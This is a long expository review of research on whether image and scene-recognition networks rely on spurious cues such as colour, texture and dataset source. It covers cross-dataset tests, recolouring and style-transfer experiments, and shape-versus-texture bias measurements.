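The 13 most reliable Mechanical Turk workers scored 68.5% on the same 397-way task, choosing from a menu with one example photograph per category. They mostly confused similar kinds of places, such as a food court and a fast-food restaurant. The classifier that used all the features also confused unrelated places, such as a skatepark and the inside of a van, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to spurious visual matches.

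The classifier also did better than people on some categories, which is harder to explain. In a poster by Xiao, Hays and colleagues, the 2010 classifier scored 75% on sandbars and people scored 5%. On landfills, the classifier scored 65% and people 23%. People did better on bedrooms, scoring 100% to the classifier's 10%.

The result for landfills is suspicious because SUN also has a category for garbage dumps, which Places later merged with landfills. The classifier may have learned accidental differences between the image searches. Or it may have legitimately inferred SUN's written rules for separating similar categories, since it had 50 examples while the workers saw only one. Either way, simple image statistics were enough to distinguish the two sets of photographs.

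The choice of photographs probably inflates all these scores. Xiao and colleagues had people judge how typical each photograph was of its category. The classifier with all features got about 50% of the most typical quarter right, but only 23% of the least typical quarter. Web searches and quick yes-or-no sorting probably favour typical photographs, and a collection that favours them will make simple cues look more reliable than they are in the world.

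### What is lost without colour

A cue can perform well alone but add little to the others, because cues overlap. In the 2014 comparison, Overfeat scored 40.3% by itself, and the hand-designed descriptions together scored 37.5%. Combining them gave 42.7%, so leaving out Overfeat lowered the score by only 5.2 points.

The combined score shows almost nothing about what colour adds, because Xiao and colleagues weighted each description by the fourth power of its accuracy. The accuracies on 397 categories give HOG, the best hand-designed description at 26.3%, about 1,500 times the weight of colour by region.

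One could measure how much colour helps a scene network directly by training one copy on the colour photographs in Places and another on greyscale versions, then comparing their accuracy on each category. The second network could learn to use shape, texture and layout instead, so any remaining gap would be a fair estimate of what colour adds for that kind of network. The human results suggest that the gap would be larger for forests and beaches than for offices.

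Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained networks only on colour images from six collections of objects, animals and flowers. They then tested the networks on normal photographs, greyscale ones, and ones with the red, green and blue channels switched. The networks did best on normal colours, less well on greyscale and worst on switched colours. People show the same order, but their performance drops much less.

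The drop in accuracy depended more on the dataset than on the network's design. Greyscale lowered accuracy far more on a dataset of 200 bird species than on one of 37 cat and dog breeds. Singh and colleagues suggest that the number of categories may matter, or that colour may be more diagnostic of some categories than others. Either explanation could apply to scenes, but they did not test scenes.

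Their design tests something different from a comparison of two separately trained networks. A network trained only on colour photographs may fail on grey ones because it relied on colour, or partly because grey input is unfamiliar. It also may not have learned other cues that would have worked equally well. Singh and colleagues found some sign of this. Networks first trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy without colour, and training with randomly altered colours reduced the loss further, although it did not improve accuracy on normal photographs. Recolouring tests on trained scene networks have the same problem with unfamiliar input.

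### Whether colour and texture are fair evidence

There is a good case for letting a scene network use colour and texture. Xiao and colleagues argued in 2010 that the materials of a place, such as snow, grass, water or wood, can define its function just as its shape or objects can. In *Basic level scene understanding*, Xiao, Hays and colleagues (2013) asked people what distinguished one group of scenes from another and reduced the answers to 102 attributes, 38 of them materials. In a photograph, a material shows up mainly as colour and texture. A program that could not use the appearance of snow would have trouble recognising ski slopes. People also use colour to recognise scenes, at least natural ones.

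This defence works only as far as the cue also predicts the place outside the dataset. In SUN, every bathtub that annotators outlined is in a bathroom, and every barn has sky above it. Xiao and colleagues point out that the barn rule describes the database, not all possible pictures, since anyone can photograph a barn without the sky. The same applies to materials. Canyons and beaches both may or may not have water, so water separates them only if the photographers happened to favour beaches with water and canyons without it.

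An older benchmark of 15 scene categories is a more extreme case, because several of its categories consist of greyscale photographs, as Xiao and colleagues mention in a footnote. If the others are in colour, a classifier can rule out many labels just by checking whether a photograph has any colour. Colour by region scores 43.4% on this benchmark, compared with 6.7% for guessing, and some of that accuracy may come from detecting greyscale photographs rather than from the colours of the places.

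People are partly protected from accidental colour cues in a dataset because they have seen forests in several seasons and in black-and-white films. They make few errors when the colour is missing. A classifier trained on 50 photographs per category hasn't been exposed to that variety, and its score is the same whether it has learned that forests are green or that one group of photographs came from a greyscale archive. Researchers have to test it on photographs from another source to find out which it has learned.

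## Testing on photographs from other collections and countries

A cross-dataset test trains a classifier on one collection and tests it on another with the same categories. If the classifier relies on a spurious cue that the second collection lacks, its accuracy should fall. But two collections usually differ in many ways, and a program can tell them apart using surprisingly little information.

### Guessing where a photograph came from

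Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a linear classifier to identify which of 12 collections a photograph came from. The collections included ImageNet, SUN and the 15-category scene benchmark. With 1,000 training photographs from each collection, the classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Its accuracy was still rising as more training photographs were added.

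Some collections focus on whole scenes and others on single objects, which partly explains why a classifier can tell them apart. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test with cars cut out of the photographs in five collections. The classifier still named the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views of cars, while ImageNet had many racing cars.

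These differences affect how well a program finds cars. Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six collections and scored it by average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks photographs with a car above those without. The mean was 53.4% on photographs from the training collection and 27.5% on those from the other five. They suggest several causes: collections favour certain kinds of image, photographers frame objects in similar ways, and annotators use words differently.

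They also blame the photographs that do not show the object. A boat classifier may learn to detect water unless its training set includes many photographs of water without boats. To check whether each collection had enough such variety, they tested car detectors against car-free image regions from all six collections instead of just one. Average precision on SUN's cars fell from 67.6% to 53.8%. For a scene network, the photographs without the target scene come from the other categories on its list. If none of those categories has green water, nothing in training discourages the network from labelling any scene with green water a swimming hole.

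Newer collections are far larger, but networks can identify them even more easily. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern convolutional network on a million images from each of three web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% on the same task. As a control, Liu and He trained a network to tell apart three random samples from a single collection. It could memorise small training sets but did no better than chance on new images, so the 84.7% reflects real differences between the collections.

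### Which cues give a collection away

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, looked for those differences by removing most of the information from each image and training a new network on what was left. They used the same three collections but a shorter training run, and a network trained this way on intact images reached 82.0% accuracy.

| What the network received | Accuracy (%) |
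|---|---|
| Intact images | 82.0 |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1 |
| Coarse pattern only, in grey | 70.4 |
| Map of object and surface types | 69.8 |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8 |
| All pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| Average colour | 48.5 |
| Guessing | 33.3 |

Average colour helped tell the collections apart mainly because YFCC's images are darker than the others. When Zeng and colleagues shuffled 16-pixel squares within each image, accuracy stayed close to 82%, so the network hardly needed the layout. The percentages do not add up to a whole because the same difference can show in several rows. For example, a collection with many product photographs has distinctive outlines, captions and colours.

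Some of the fine detail may have nothing to do with what the images show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that the three collections contain images of different original sizes, and that resizing an image to the network's input size leaves faint traces. They gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and the networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging it lowered accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

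Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the earlier accuracies suggest. They grouped the images by content with DINOv2, a general image network trained without labels, and the three resulting groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time. This probably understates the difference, because if one collection has more beaches and another more kitchens, grouping by content will produce a beach group and a kitchen group, and neither will match a collection. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features reached 67%. The source can also be identified from the captions 64% of the time, which suggests a difference in content because a caption is unlikely to preserve traces of resizing.

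None of this proves that a scene network uses such traces. A trace that is equally common under every scene label carries no information about the label. It becomes a spurious cue only when some categories draw a larger share of their photographs from one source than others.

### Places, SUN and ImageNet on 88 shared categories

In *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database*, Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2014) ran the cross-dataset test for scenes on the 88 categories that Places, SUN and ImageNet share. They extracted features from every photograph with a network already trained on ImageNet, then trained a linear classifier on the features from each collection. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies in per cent when trained on all the available training photographs.

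| Test photographs | Trained on Places | Trained on SUN | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 54.2 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| SUN | 69.5 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| ImageNet | 60.3 | 49.2 | 65.6 |

The classifier trained on Places scored 15 points higher on SUN's photographs than on new photographs from Places. SUN's photographs are more typical of their categories, which probably makes them easier. Complete networks show the same pattern on the 205 categories of Places205. In their later description of Places, Zhou and colleagues report that VGG16, which had no training on SUN, scored 58.9% on Places photographs and 74.6% on SUN photographs.

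Comparing numbers along a row is therefore safer, because the test photographs are the same. The classifier trained on ImageNet fell 21 points, from 65.6% on ImageNet to 44.6% on Places. But even the classifier trained on Places reached only 54.2% on the Places photographs, so about 11 of the 21 points may only reflect that those photographs are harder. The other 10 come from training on a different collection, which can lower the score for several reasons. One is the amount of training data. The classifier trained on Places could beat the one trained on SUN on SUN's own test because Places has far more photographs. When the numbers of training photographs were equal, the classifier trained on the same collection as the test always did best.

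Label definitions also differ between datasets. In ImageNet, "elevator" is an object, while in Places the label depends on whether the photographer stood inside the elevator, in front of its door or in the lobby, a distinction that a classifier could not learn from ImageNet's elevator images.

Similar accuracy on Places and SUN doesn't show that Places is free of spurious cues, either. A network that learns such a cue from Places can be just as accurate on SUN if the cue appears with the same scenes in both sets of web photographs.

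### Objects and scenes at different scales

The apparent size of things in a photograph can also lower accuracy. Herranz and colleagues enlarged scene photographs to several sizes, cut them into patches of 227 by 227 pixels, and extracted features from each patch with two AlexNets, one trained on Places and the other on ImageNet. The Places network did best when a patch covered the whole photograph. The ImageNet network did best at intermediate scales and overtook the Places network once patches shrank to about 35% of the photograph's width, when they were more likely to show an object than a scene.

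Combining the two networks, each at a scale that suited it, gave 64.1% accuracy on SUN397. At all seven scales, the Places network alone gave 63.8% and the ImageNet network alone gave 58.7%. A network trained on one collection can thus do badly on another partly because things appear larger or smaller in the new photographs than they did in training, even if the colours and objects that go with each label are the same.

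### Photographs from the United States and Asia

Testing on photographs from another country is closer to how a scene network would be used. In *GeoNet*, Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) built a scene benchmark called GeoPlaces from the Places205 photographs whose Flickr pages record a location. The United States had enough of these for both training and testing, but Asia had only 27,000, which they used as the Asian test set. They collected Asian training photographs by searching Flickr for the category names in English and six other languages, and used the uploaders' tags as labels. They then trained a separate ResNet-50 on each region's photographs.

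| Trained on | Tested on US photographs | Tested on Asian photographs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56.4% | 36.3% |
| Asia | 21.0% | 49.6% |

The accuracy of the network trained on American photographs fell by 20 points on photographs from Asia. Confusion between similar categories, such as train stations and subway stations, cannot explain much of this drop, because top-5 accuracy also fell by 22 points, from 85.2% to 63.3%. The network trained on Asian photographs did 13 points better on the same Asian photographs. Training in the wrong region may reduce accuracy by more than this, since uploaders' tags are less reliable than the labels in Places and probably lowered the Asian network's accuracy. The unreliable tags also make the Asian network's 21.0% accuracy on American photographs hard to interpret.

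Kalluri and colleagues describe the possible changes with a formula:

P(x, y) = P(b | y) × P(f | y) × P(y)

Here x is the photograph, y its label, b the background and f the foreground objects. A change in the first factor is a "context shift", in which the surroundings that go with a label look different. A change in the second is a "design shift", as when castles in two regions have different shapes. A change in the third is a "prior shift", in which some categories become more common. For example, monasteries and outdoor markets are more common in the Asian photographs, and baseball stadiums in the American ones.

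They measured the effect of category frequencies by keeping only 200 to 300 photographs per category and dropping the categories that had fewer, about a quarter of the total. The loss shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 points. Unequal frequencies seem to account for around a third of the original loss, although the shorter list of categories may also have reduced it.

The remaining loss comes from context, design and anything else that differs, and Kalluri and colleagues do not divide it further for scenes. Their formula assumes that background and foreground are independent once the label is known, which is doubtful for real rooms, where furniture and walls often share a style. The formula also does not separate spurious cues from proper ones. In their example of a living room, the sofa and table are the foreground and the floor, ceiling and walls are the background, even though walls are more essential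 to a living room than any particular sofa. They acknowledge that context may be useful for recognising scenes.

One error does resemble a shortcut. The American network labelled an Asian kitchen "art studio", and a heat map of the regions that most affected the answer highlighted the background. This is only one case, and a heat map shows where the evidence is, but not whether its colour, texture or shape mattered.

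Kalluri and colleagues also tried eight methods that add unlabelled Asian photographs to the American training set. All eight scored lower than training on the American photographs alone, and the best scored 34.7%.

### Separating the causes of a drop

Several controls can narrow down why accuracy fell, though few studies use more than one or two.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Different category frequencies | Use equal numbers of photographs per category in both collections |
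| Different label definitions | Have the same people relabel both test sets with one set of definitions |
| Poorer or harder photographs | Match size and compression, and test people and a network from the second collection on the same photographs |
| A lost spurious cue | Calculate accuracy separately for photographs with and without the cue |

To illustrate the last control, suppose that a network recognises 90% of swimming holes with green water and 50% of those with blue water in each of two collections. If 80% of the swimming holes in the first collection have green water, its accuracy there is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. In the second, where half have green water, its accuracy is 70%. The change in the mix of colours accounts for the entire 12-point drop. If accuracy had instead fallen by 12 points for each colour, the researcher would have to look for another cause.

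This calculation requires someone to record the cue in every test photograph, and neither the 88-category comparison nor GeoPlaces has such a record for water, walls or foliage. Even with one, green water may occur mostly in photographs with trees or poor light, so an effect of the trees or light might be mistaken for an effect of the colour.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a text question, and answer in words. They learn from far more varied images than a network trained only on Places, but evidence from GeoPlaces suggests this may not protect them when they are tested on other regions. Kalluri and colleagues took a large version of CLIP, already trained on 400 million captioned images, and trained it further on American scenes. It still did worse on Asian scenes than the same network trained further on Asian scenes. Web captions are also geographically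 uneven. In one large English collection, Basu and colleagues traced 77.2% of the captions that gave a location to 15 countries.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected spurious correlations from the mistakes of one such model, GPT-4o, which had wrongly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of those cases, an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature present. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because with only ten pictures of each kind, a model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would show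 a gap that large about 13% of the time.

The researchers sorted the 124 correlations into six categories. In 37.1% of cases, the most eye-catching thing in the picture misled the model. In 33.1%, the model relied on an object that usually accompanies another, for example by labelling a person walking with ski poles as skiing. The other categories are background context, physical properties such as texture, visual resemblance, and spatial relationships, which has only two cases. In one example of background context, a model labels a person as wet because they are near a lake.

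On the 124 original images, 15 models scored between 15 and 38%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models tend to do badly on the same questions. The generated pictures with the misleading feature are a somewhat fairer test, and the models scored 23 to 51% on them, compared with 64 to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

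When Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering, its score on the original images rose from 16 to 42%. Further training on generated pictures of some correlations raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 35 to 78% on correlations left out of that training. But the test covered only about 25 correlations, and the model lost about 14 points in overall performance.

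Most of these questions concern people and objects, with the setting as a possible distraction. Two other benchmarks also test how the setting affects object recognition. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) edits photographs to include objects that fit the scene to different degrees. The surroundings helped models name objects that belonged there but distracted them from objects that did not. In *ORIC* (2025), models answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. They did well on ordinary questions but struggled when an unexpected object was present or an expected one was missing.

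Less research has examined the reverse direction, in which models use objects to name the place. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) tested two models, LLaVA and InternVL, on whole photographs and on versions with all but one object hidden. The models named the scene correctly in 96.2% and 97.0% of the whole photographs. When only one object was visible, both did much better on outdoor scenes than on indoor ones.

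It is reasonable for a network to rely on a single object when nothing else is visible. A test for shortcuts would keep the rest of the scene visible and add an object, colour or texture associated with the wrong label.

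## Changing the colour or surface of part of a photograph

Researchers can test whether a network relies on a property, such as the colour of the water, by changing only that property in a photograph and checking whether the network's label changes. They call the edited copy a counterfactual image because it shows how the photograph would look if that property alone were different. Both versions show the same place from the same position, so differences between collections or countries cannot explain a change of label. Flaws in the edit can explain it, however, and much of the work on these tests has gone into ruling them out.

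### The need for a control change

Suppose a network correctly labels 90% of a set of swimming-hole photographs with green water, and a researcher then turns the water blue in all of them. The photographs still show swimming holes, so any other label is still an error. If accuracy falls to 60%, the edit has reduced it by 30 percentage points.

Some of those errors may have nothing to do with blue water. The edit may have left a hard edge around the pool, or produced a blue that no camera records. To estimate this, the researcher can make a second copy of each photograph with a control change, for example by shifting the colour of an equally large area of rock by the same distance in L\*a\*b\* space. If accuracy falls to 80% on these copies, then

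effect of the cue = drop after changing the cue − drop after the control change = 30 − 10 = 20 points

The subtraction assumes that odd-looking rock disrupts the network as much as an odd-looking pool does, and that the colour of the rock is not also a cue. It therefore helps to check the wrong predictions too. A network that associates blue water with grottos should mostly predict "grotto" after the edit. If its predictions are spread over many unrelated labels, the edit has probably just damaged the picture.

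### Recolouring scene photographs

The largest recolouring test on scenes comes from *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019), a paper on how to mislead networks. It used 3,000 photographs from Places365, 50 from each of 60 categories that a competition on photo privacy had marked as sensitive. For each photograph, the researchers searched for colours that would change the label given by a ResNet-50. They then tested the recoloured photographs on a ResNet-18 and an AlexNet, neither of which had been used in the search.

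One method shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture at random. ColorFool, the researchers' own method, leaves people unchanged, keeps plants, water and sky within a range of natural colours, and lets walls, curtains and other things take any colour. The table gives the percentage of photographs whose label changed.

| Change to the photographs | ResNet-50 (used in the search) | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
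|---|---|---|---|
| Random hue and saturation | 94 | 56 | 71 |
| ColorFool without its colour limits | 96 | 34 | 51 |
| ColorFool with natural-looking colours | 96 | 33 | 49 |
| Faint pixel noise, no recolouring | 100 | 28 | 7 |

The ResNet-50 figures are a worst case, because the search could try many colours on the same photograph and needed only one to succeed. If a random recolouring changed the label 1% of the time, 300 attempts would change the label of about 95% of photographs (1 − 0.99^300). The last row is a rough control. Noise too faint for people to notice changed the label every time when the researchers tailored it to ResNet-50, so we can learn little about colour from a figure near 100% in that column.

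The other two columns are more informative, because each network was tested on only one recoloured version of each photograph. Random colours changed AlexNet's label ten times as often as the noise did, which suggests that large colour changes affect scene networks in general. But these colours had already changed a similar network's labels, so colours picked without a search would probably change fewer. The recolouring is also a much bigger change than the noise, so the noise is a poor control for the size of the change.

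A changed label is not always a new mistake. Shamsabadi and colleagues counted any change from a network's first answer, even if that answer was wrong, and the three networks labelled only 55%, 53% and 47% of the original photographs correctly. Where two labels fit almost equally well, as with "patio" and "restaurant patio", a small shift in the scores can also change the label without much change in what the network has recognised.

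Removing ColorFool's colour limits made almost no difference to ResNet-18 and AlexNet, so unnatural colours in plants, water and sky do not seem to have misled them. However, many of the photographs may be of rooms, with little plant life, water or sky to recolour. It is also uncertain how natural the pictures look to people. The researchers used a program that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph. ColorFool's pictures scored 5.22 and the originals 5.02, but the random recolourings, which the researchers describe as unnatural, scored 5.05. The program evidently does not give lower scores for unnatural colours, and the researchers report no test of whether people still recognised the places.

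The new label can show which colours a network associates with which category. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, searched for colours that would make an ImageNet network give a particular wrong label. The colours they found were often typical of that label. In one picture of a car, the road turned from grey to blue and the network labelled the picture "tench", a fish often photographed with blue water in ImageNet. Pictures relabelled "golf cart" turned green. This pattern would be expected if the network uses colour as evidence for a category. However, Bhattad and colleagues do not report how often it occurred, and their pictures came from an object dataset rather than a scene dataset.

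### Average sensitivity to colour

Measuring average sensitivity requires applying the same change to every photograph and counting all the results. Singh and colleagues did this with greyscale and switched colour channels. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports the accuracy of nine models as the hue of ImageNet photographs rotates through a full circle in 36-degree steps. No comparable test on Places seems to exist.

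The same operation can change one dataset more than another. Singh and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to measure how far each recolouring shifted the distribution of red, green and blue values. The table compares these divergences with the accuracy of networks trained from scratch.

| Collection | Size of the change to greyscale | Accuracy in colour (%) | Accuracy in greyscale (%) |
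|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 0.10 | 61.4 | 12.4 |
| Flowers | 0.09 | 92.0 | 16.9 |
| STL-10 (ten kinds of object) | 0.06 | 70.3 | 64.1 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 0.04 | 68.6 | 47.8 |

The networks for the two collections that changed most also lost the most accuracy, so the networks may differ less in their dependence on colour than the accuracies alone suggest. But the size of the change does not fully explain the losses, since the cat and dog network lost more accuracy than the STL-10 network after a smaller change. A comparison between scene categories would also need to measure how much the images change, because converting to greyscale presumably alters a photograph of a flower garden far more than one of a car park.

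### Restyling one kind of thing at a time

Recolouring a whole photograph does not show which part of it mattered. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) built a program that changes the surface of one kind of thing wherever it appears in a collection of photographs. They built it mainly to test a method for editing a network's weights, but it also measures what a trained network is sensitive to.

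The program first looks for a concept, such as "bed" or "grass", using two existing networks that outline objects and surfaces. One knows 182 concepts and the other 1,230. A concept counts as present if it covers at least 100 pixels, about 0.15% of a Places photograph at the size they used. The program then restyles the outlined region by style transfer, a technique that gives one picture the colours and textures of another while keeping its main contours. Santurkar and colleagues chose 14 styles, including wood, snow, gravel and graffiti, with three example pictures of each. For a concept c and a category k, the sensitivity is

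drop(c, k) = accuracy on photographs of k that contain c − accuracy on the same photographs with c restyled

averaged over the styles. One can compare this drop across concepts to see which ones matter most to a network, or list the concepts with the largest drops for one category.

They applied the method to a VGG16 and a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, both about 54% accurate. For "dress", "bed" and "signboard", they plotted the drop in the categories where each concept is most common. For ResNet-18, they also plotted the concepts that mattered most to individual categories. Across their ImageNet and Places networks, they found large differences between concepts and between networks tested on the same concept. The networks were more sensitive to styles such as graffiti and autumn colours than to wood or metal.

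The specific drops they discuss in the text come from ImageNet. When they restyled grass, a VGG16's accuracy on "croquet ball" fell by 25%, while its accuracy on "collie" did not change. When they restyled trees, a ResNet-50's accuracy on "three-toed sloth" fell by more than 30% and a VGG16's by less than 5%. The Places networks had some large drops too. The researchers' editing experiments included both Places networks and used only concepts that affected at least three categories, appeared in at least 20% of each category's test photographs, and lowered accuracy on those photographs by at least 15%, so some concepts in Places must have met that standard.

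Grass is plainly a spurious cue for croquet balls, but a bed is part of what makes a room a bedroom. A bed with a graffiti pattern is still a bed, so the right label is still "bedroom". A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the network relies on how beds usually look, not that it was wrong to use the bed. The network may use beds even if accuracy doesn't drop, because restyling leaves the bed's outline and position in place. Restyling a signboard may remove good evidence of the right label, such as the word "pharmacy", by making the writing illegible.

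The method has no control edit of equal size. A bed may fill half of a bedroom photograph but only a corner of a shop photograph, so a larger drop for bedrooms could reflect a larger edit. Graffiti and autumn colours may also change more pixels than wood does, and change them more, or they may be rarer on the things being restyled. Restyling an equally large area elsewhere in the same photograph would help to separate these explanations. Averaging over 14 styles offers some protection, since a flaw peculiar to one style has little effect on the result. But most styles change colour and texture together, so the average cannot show which one the network was using.

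### Setting texture against shape

Style transfer became a common tool for such tests through an experiment on objects, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers first tried black silhouettes and line drawings, which people recognised much better than networks did. But such pictures differ from the photographs used to train the networks, so this result did not prove that the networks relied on texture. The researchers then combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat's outline and features with an elephant's skin. These pictures looked more like photographs, and each could be classified by either its shape or its texture.

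The researchers used 160 pictures of objects from 16 categories and 48 pictures of textures, all of which four ImageNet networks had labelled correctly, and made 1,280 combinations. People saw each for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score, known as shape bias, is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

and leaves out every answer that matches neither. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG16 17.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet restyled with random paintings scored 81%, so the preference for texture depended on the training pictures more than on the network's design.

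Later models score much higher. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports 87% for a very large image network, compared with 20 to 30% for most earlier models. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested three image generators as classifiers and found scores of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, close to the human average. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that prompts can move a vision-language model towards shape or texture but rarely override its usual preference completely.

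### Problems with the combined pictures

In the combined pictures, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so the network receives much more elephant skin than cat. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) repeated the test after removing the texture outside the object's outline, and the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. Halving the object's size as well raised the shape bias to 87.7%, although the share of pictures that the network labelled by either shape or texture fell from about 66% to 57%. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gradually faded the background texture, and every model's shape bias rose as the texture became fainter.

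*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the scores of ordinary networks by about as much as training on restyled pictures had raised scores on the original test. Such training may therefore partly teach a network to ignore textured backgrounds, without making it much better at recognising shapes.

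Another weakness is that the score ignores how often a network recognises anything. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of one network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures, and another that recognises 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a network can score highly by naming a few shapes correctly and otherwise giving answers that match neither shape nor texture. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that the results also vary strongly between objects, which a single average can hide.

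Many of the pictures are hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Convolutional networks choosing from all of ImageNet's labels recognised an average of 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures.

Kim and colleagues made clearer pictures that each show either a shape or a texture. They measured sensitivity to each cue as the average of 1/r, where r is the correct label's position in the network's ranking, so first place counts as 1 and tenth place as 0.1. Texture's share of the two sensitivities was 0.49 for a ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the original test. But the new test measures how well a network can use each cue alone, rather than setting the two against each other, so its results may not match what the network does when both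 are present. The balance also depends on the choice of categories, since the researchers picked ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries.

### Removing one cue

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A coarse grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, and a fine grid also breaks up local parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted 800 photographs into 16 categories. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that each kept.

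| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. But by the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. This difference in strength may explain part of the gap between 27.6% and 79.5%. Most of the photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence, so they may contain several strong cues and remain easy to recognise after losing one.

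The comparison between people and networks is sounder, because both were tested on the same edited pictures. The 6 × 6 shuffle reduced people's accuracy by a quarter and the older ResNet-50's by nearly three quarters, although modern training closed much of that gap.

### Unfamiliar pictures

As with the greyscale tests, some of a network's errors on edited pictures may come from unfamiliar input rather than the loss of a cue. Shuffling creates a grid of false edges, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such traces may themselves affect a network. They therefore tested two edits for each cue, such as greyscale and switched channels for colour, and found similar patterns. An effect that appears with both edits is less likely to come from the flaws of one, although both can still produce unfamiliar pictures.

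Singh and colleagues showed how much familiarity with altered colours can matter. A network trained on ImageNet and then on normal bird photographs scored 77.4% on normal colours and 17.6% when the colour channels were switched. When the training included randomly switched channels, followed by more training on normal photographs, it scored 71.5% on normal colours and 69.9% on switched ones. Its greyscale score rose much less, from 31.0% to 45.4%. If the network had simply learned to do without colour, its greyscale score would probably have been closer to the others, so it had probably also learned to use the contrasts that survive when channels switch places. The original low score on switched colours therefore reflects both the network's reliance on normal colours and its lack of training on abnormal ones.

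Computer graphics avoid the smears and stray patterns of style transfer. *3DB* (2021) describes a program that renders three-dimensional objects with any chosen surface. Rendering eight objects with the skins of seven animals reduced a network's accuracy on pictures it had previously labelled correctly by 90 to 95% with every skin. Faulty style transfer therefore cannot be the only reason networks fail on such pictures. But a cup with crocodile skin is still unusual however well a program draws it, and eight objects are a small sample.

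### Why scenes are harder to test

No published test seems to combine the layout of one scene with the surfaces of another to see which determines a scene network's answer. The nearest results come from Burgert and colleagues, who trained networks on five collections of aerial photographs, labelled by type of land or site, and weakened the same cues. Smoothing the texture lowered accuracy substantially in all five, more than in collections of objects or medical images, and greyscale also caused notable losses. Burgert and colleagues suggest that categories such as fields and residential areas look like textures from the air. Ground-level scenes can also look like textures when foliage or water fills the frame, but they also have horizons, walls and furniture, which aerial photographs mostly lack.

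*NeuroView* (2021) is closer in subject but has a different design. It compares a network trained on ten scene categories from Places with one trained on the same photographs plus copies in ten random styles. Both reached similar accuracy, but the second gave more strongly negative weights to early layers, whose units tend to respond to colours and textures. This suggests that training changed how the network used those units, but the study did not test it on pictures with conflicting cues. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares performance on pictures with reduced texture and pictures with reduced shape, but its networks label each pixel as part of a road, a car and so on rather than naming the whole place.

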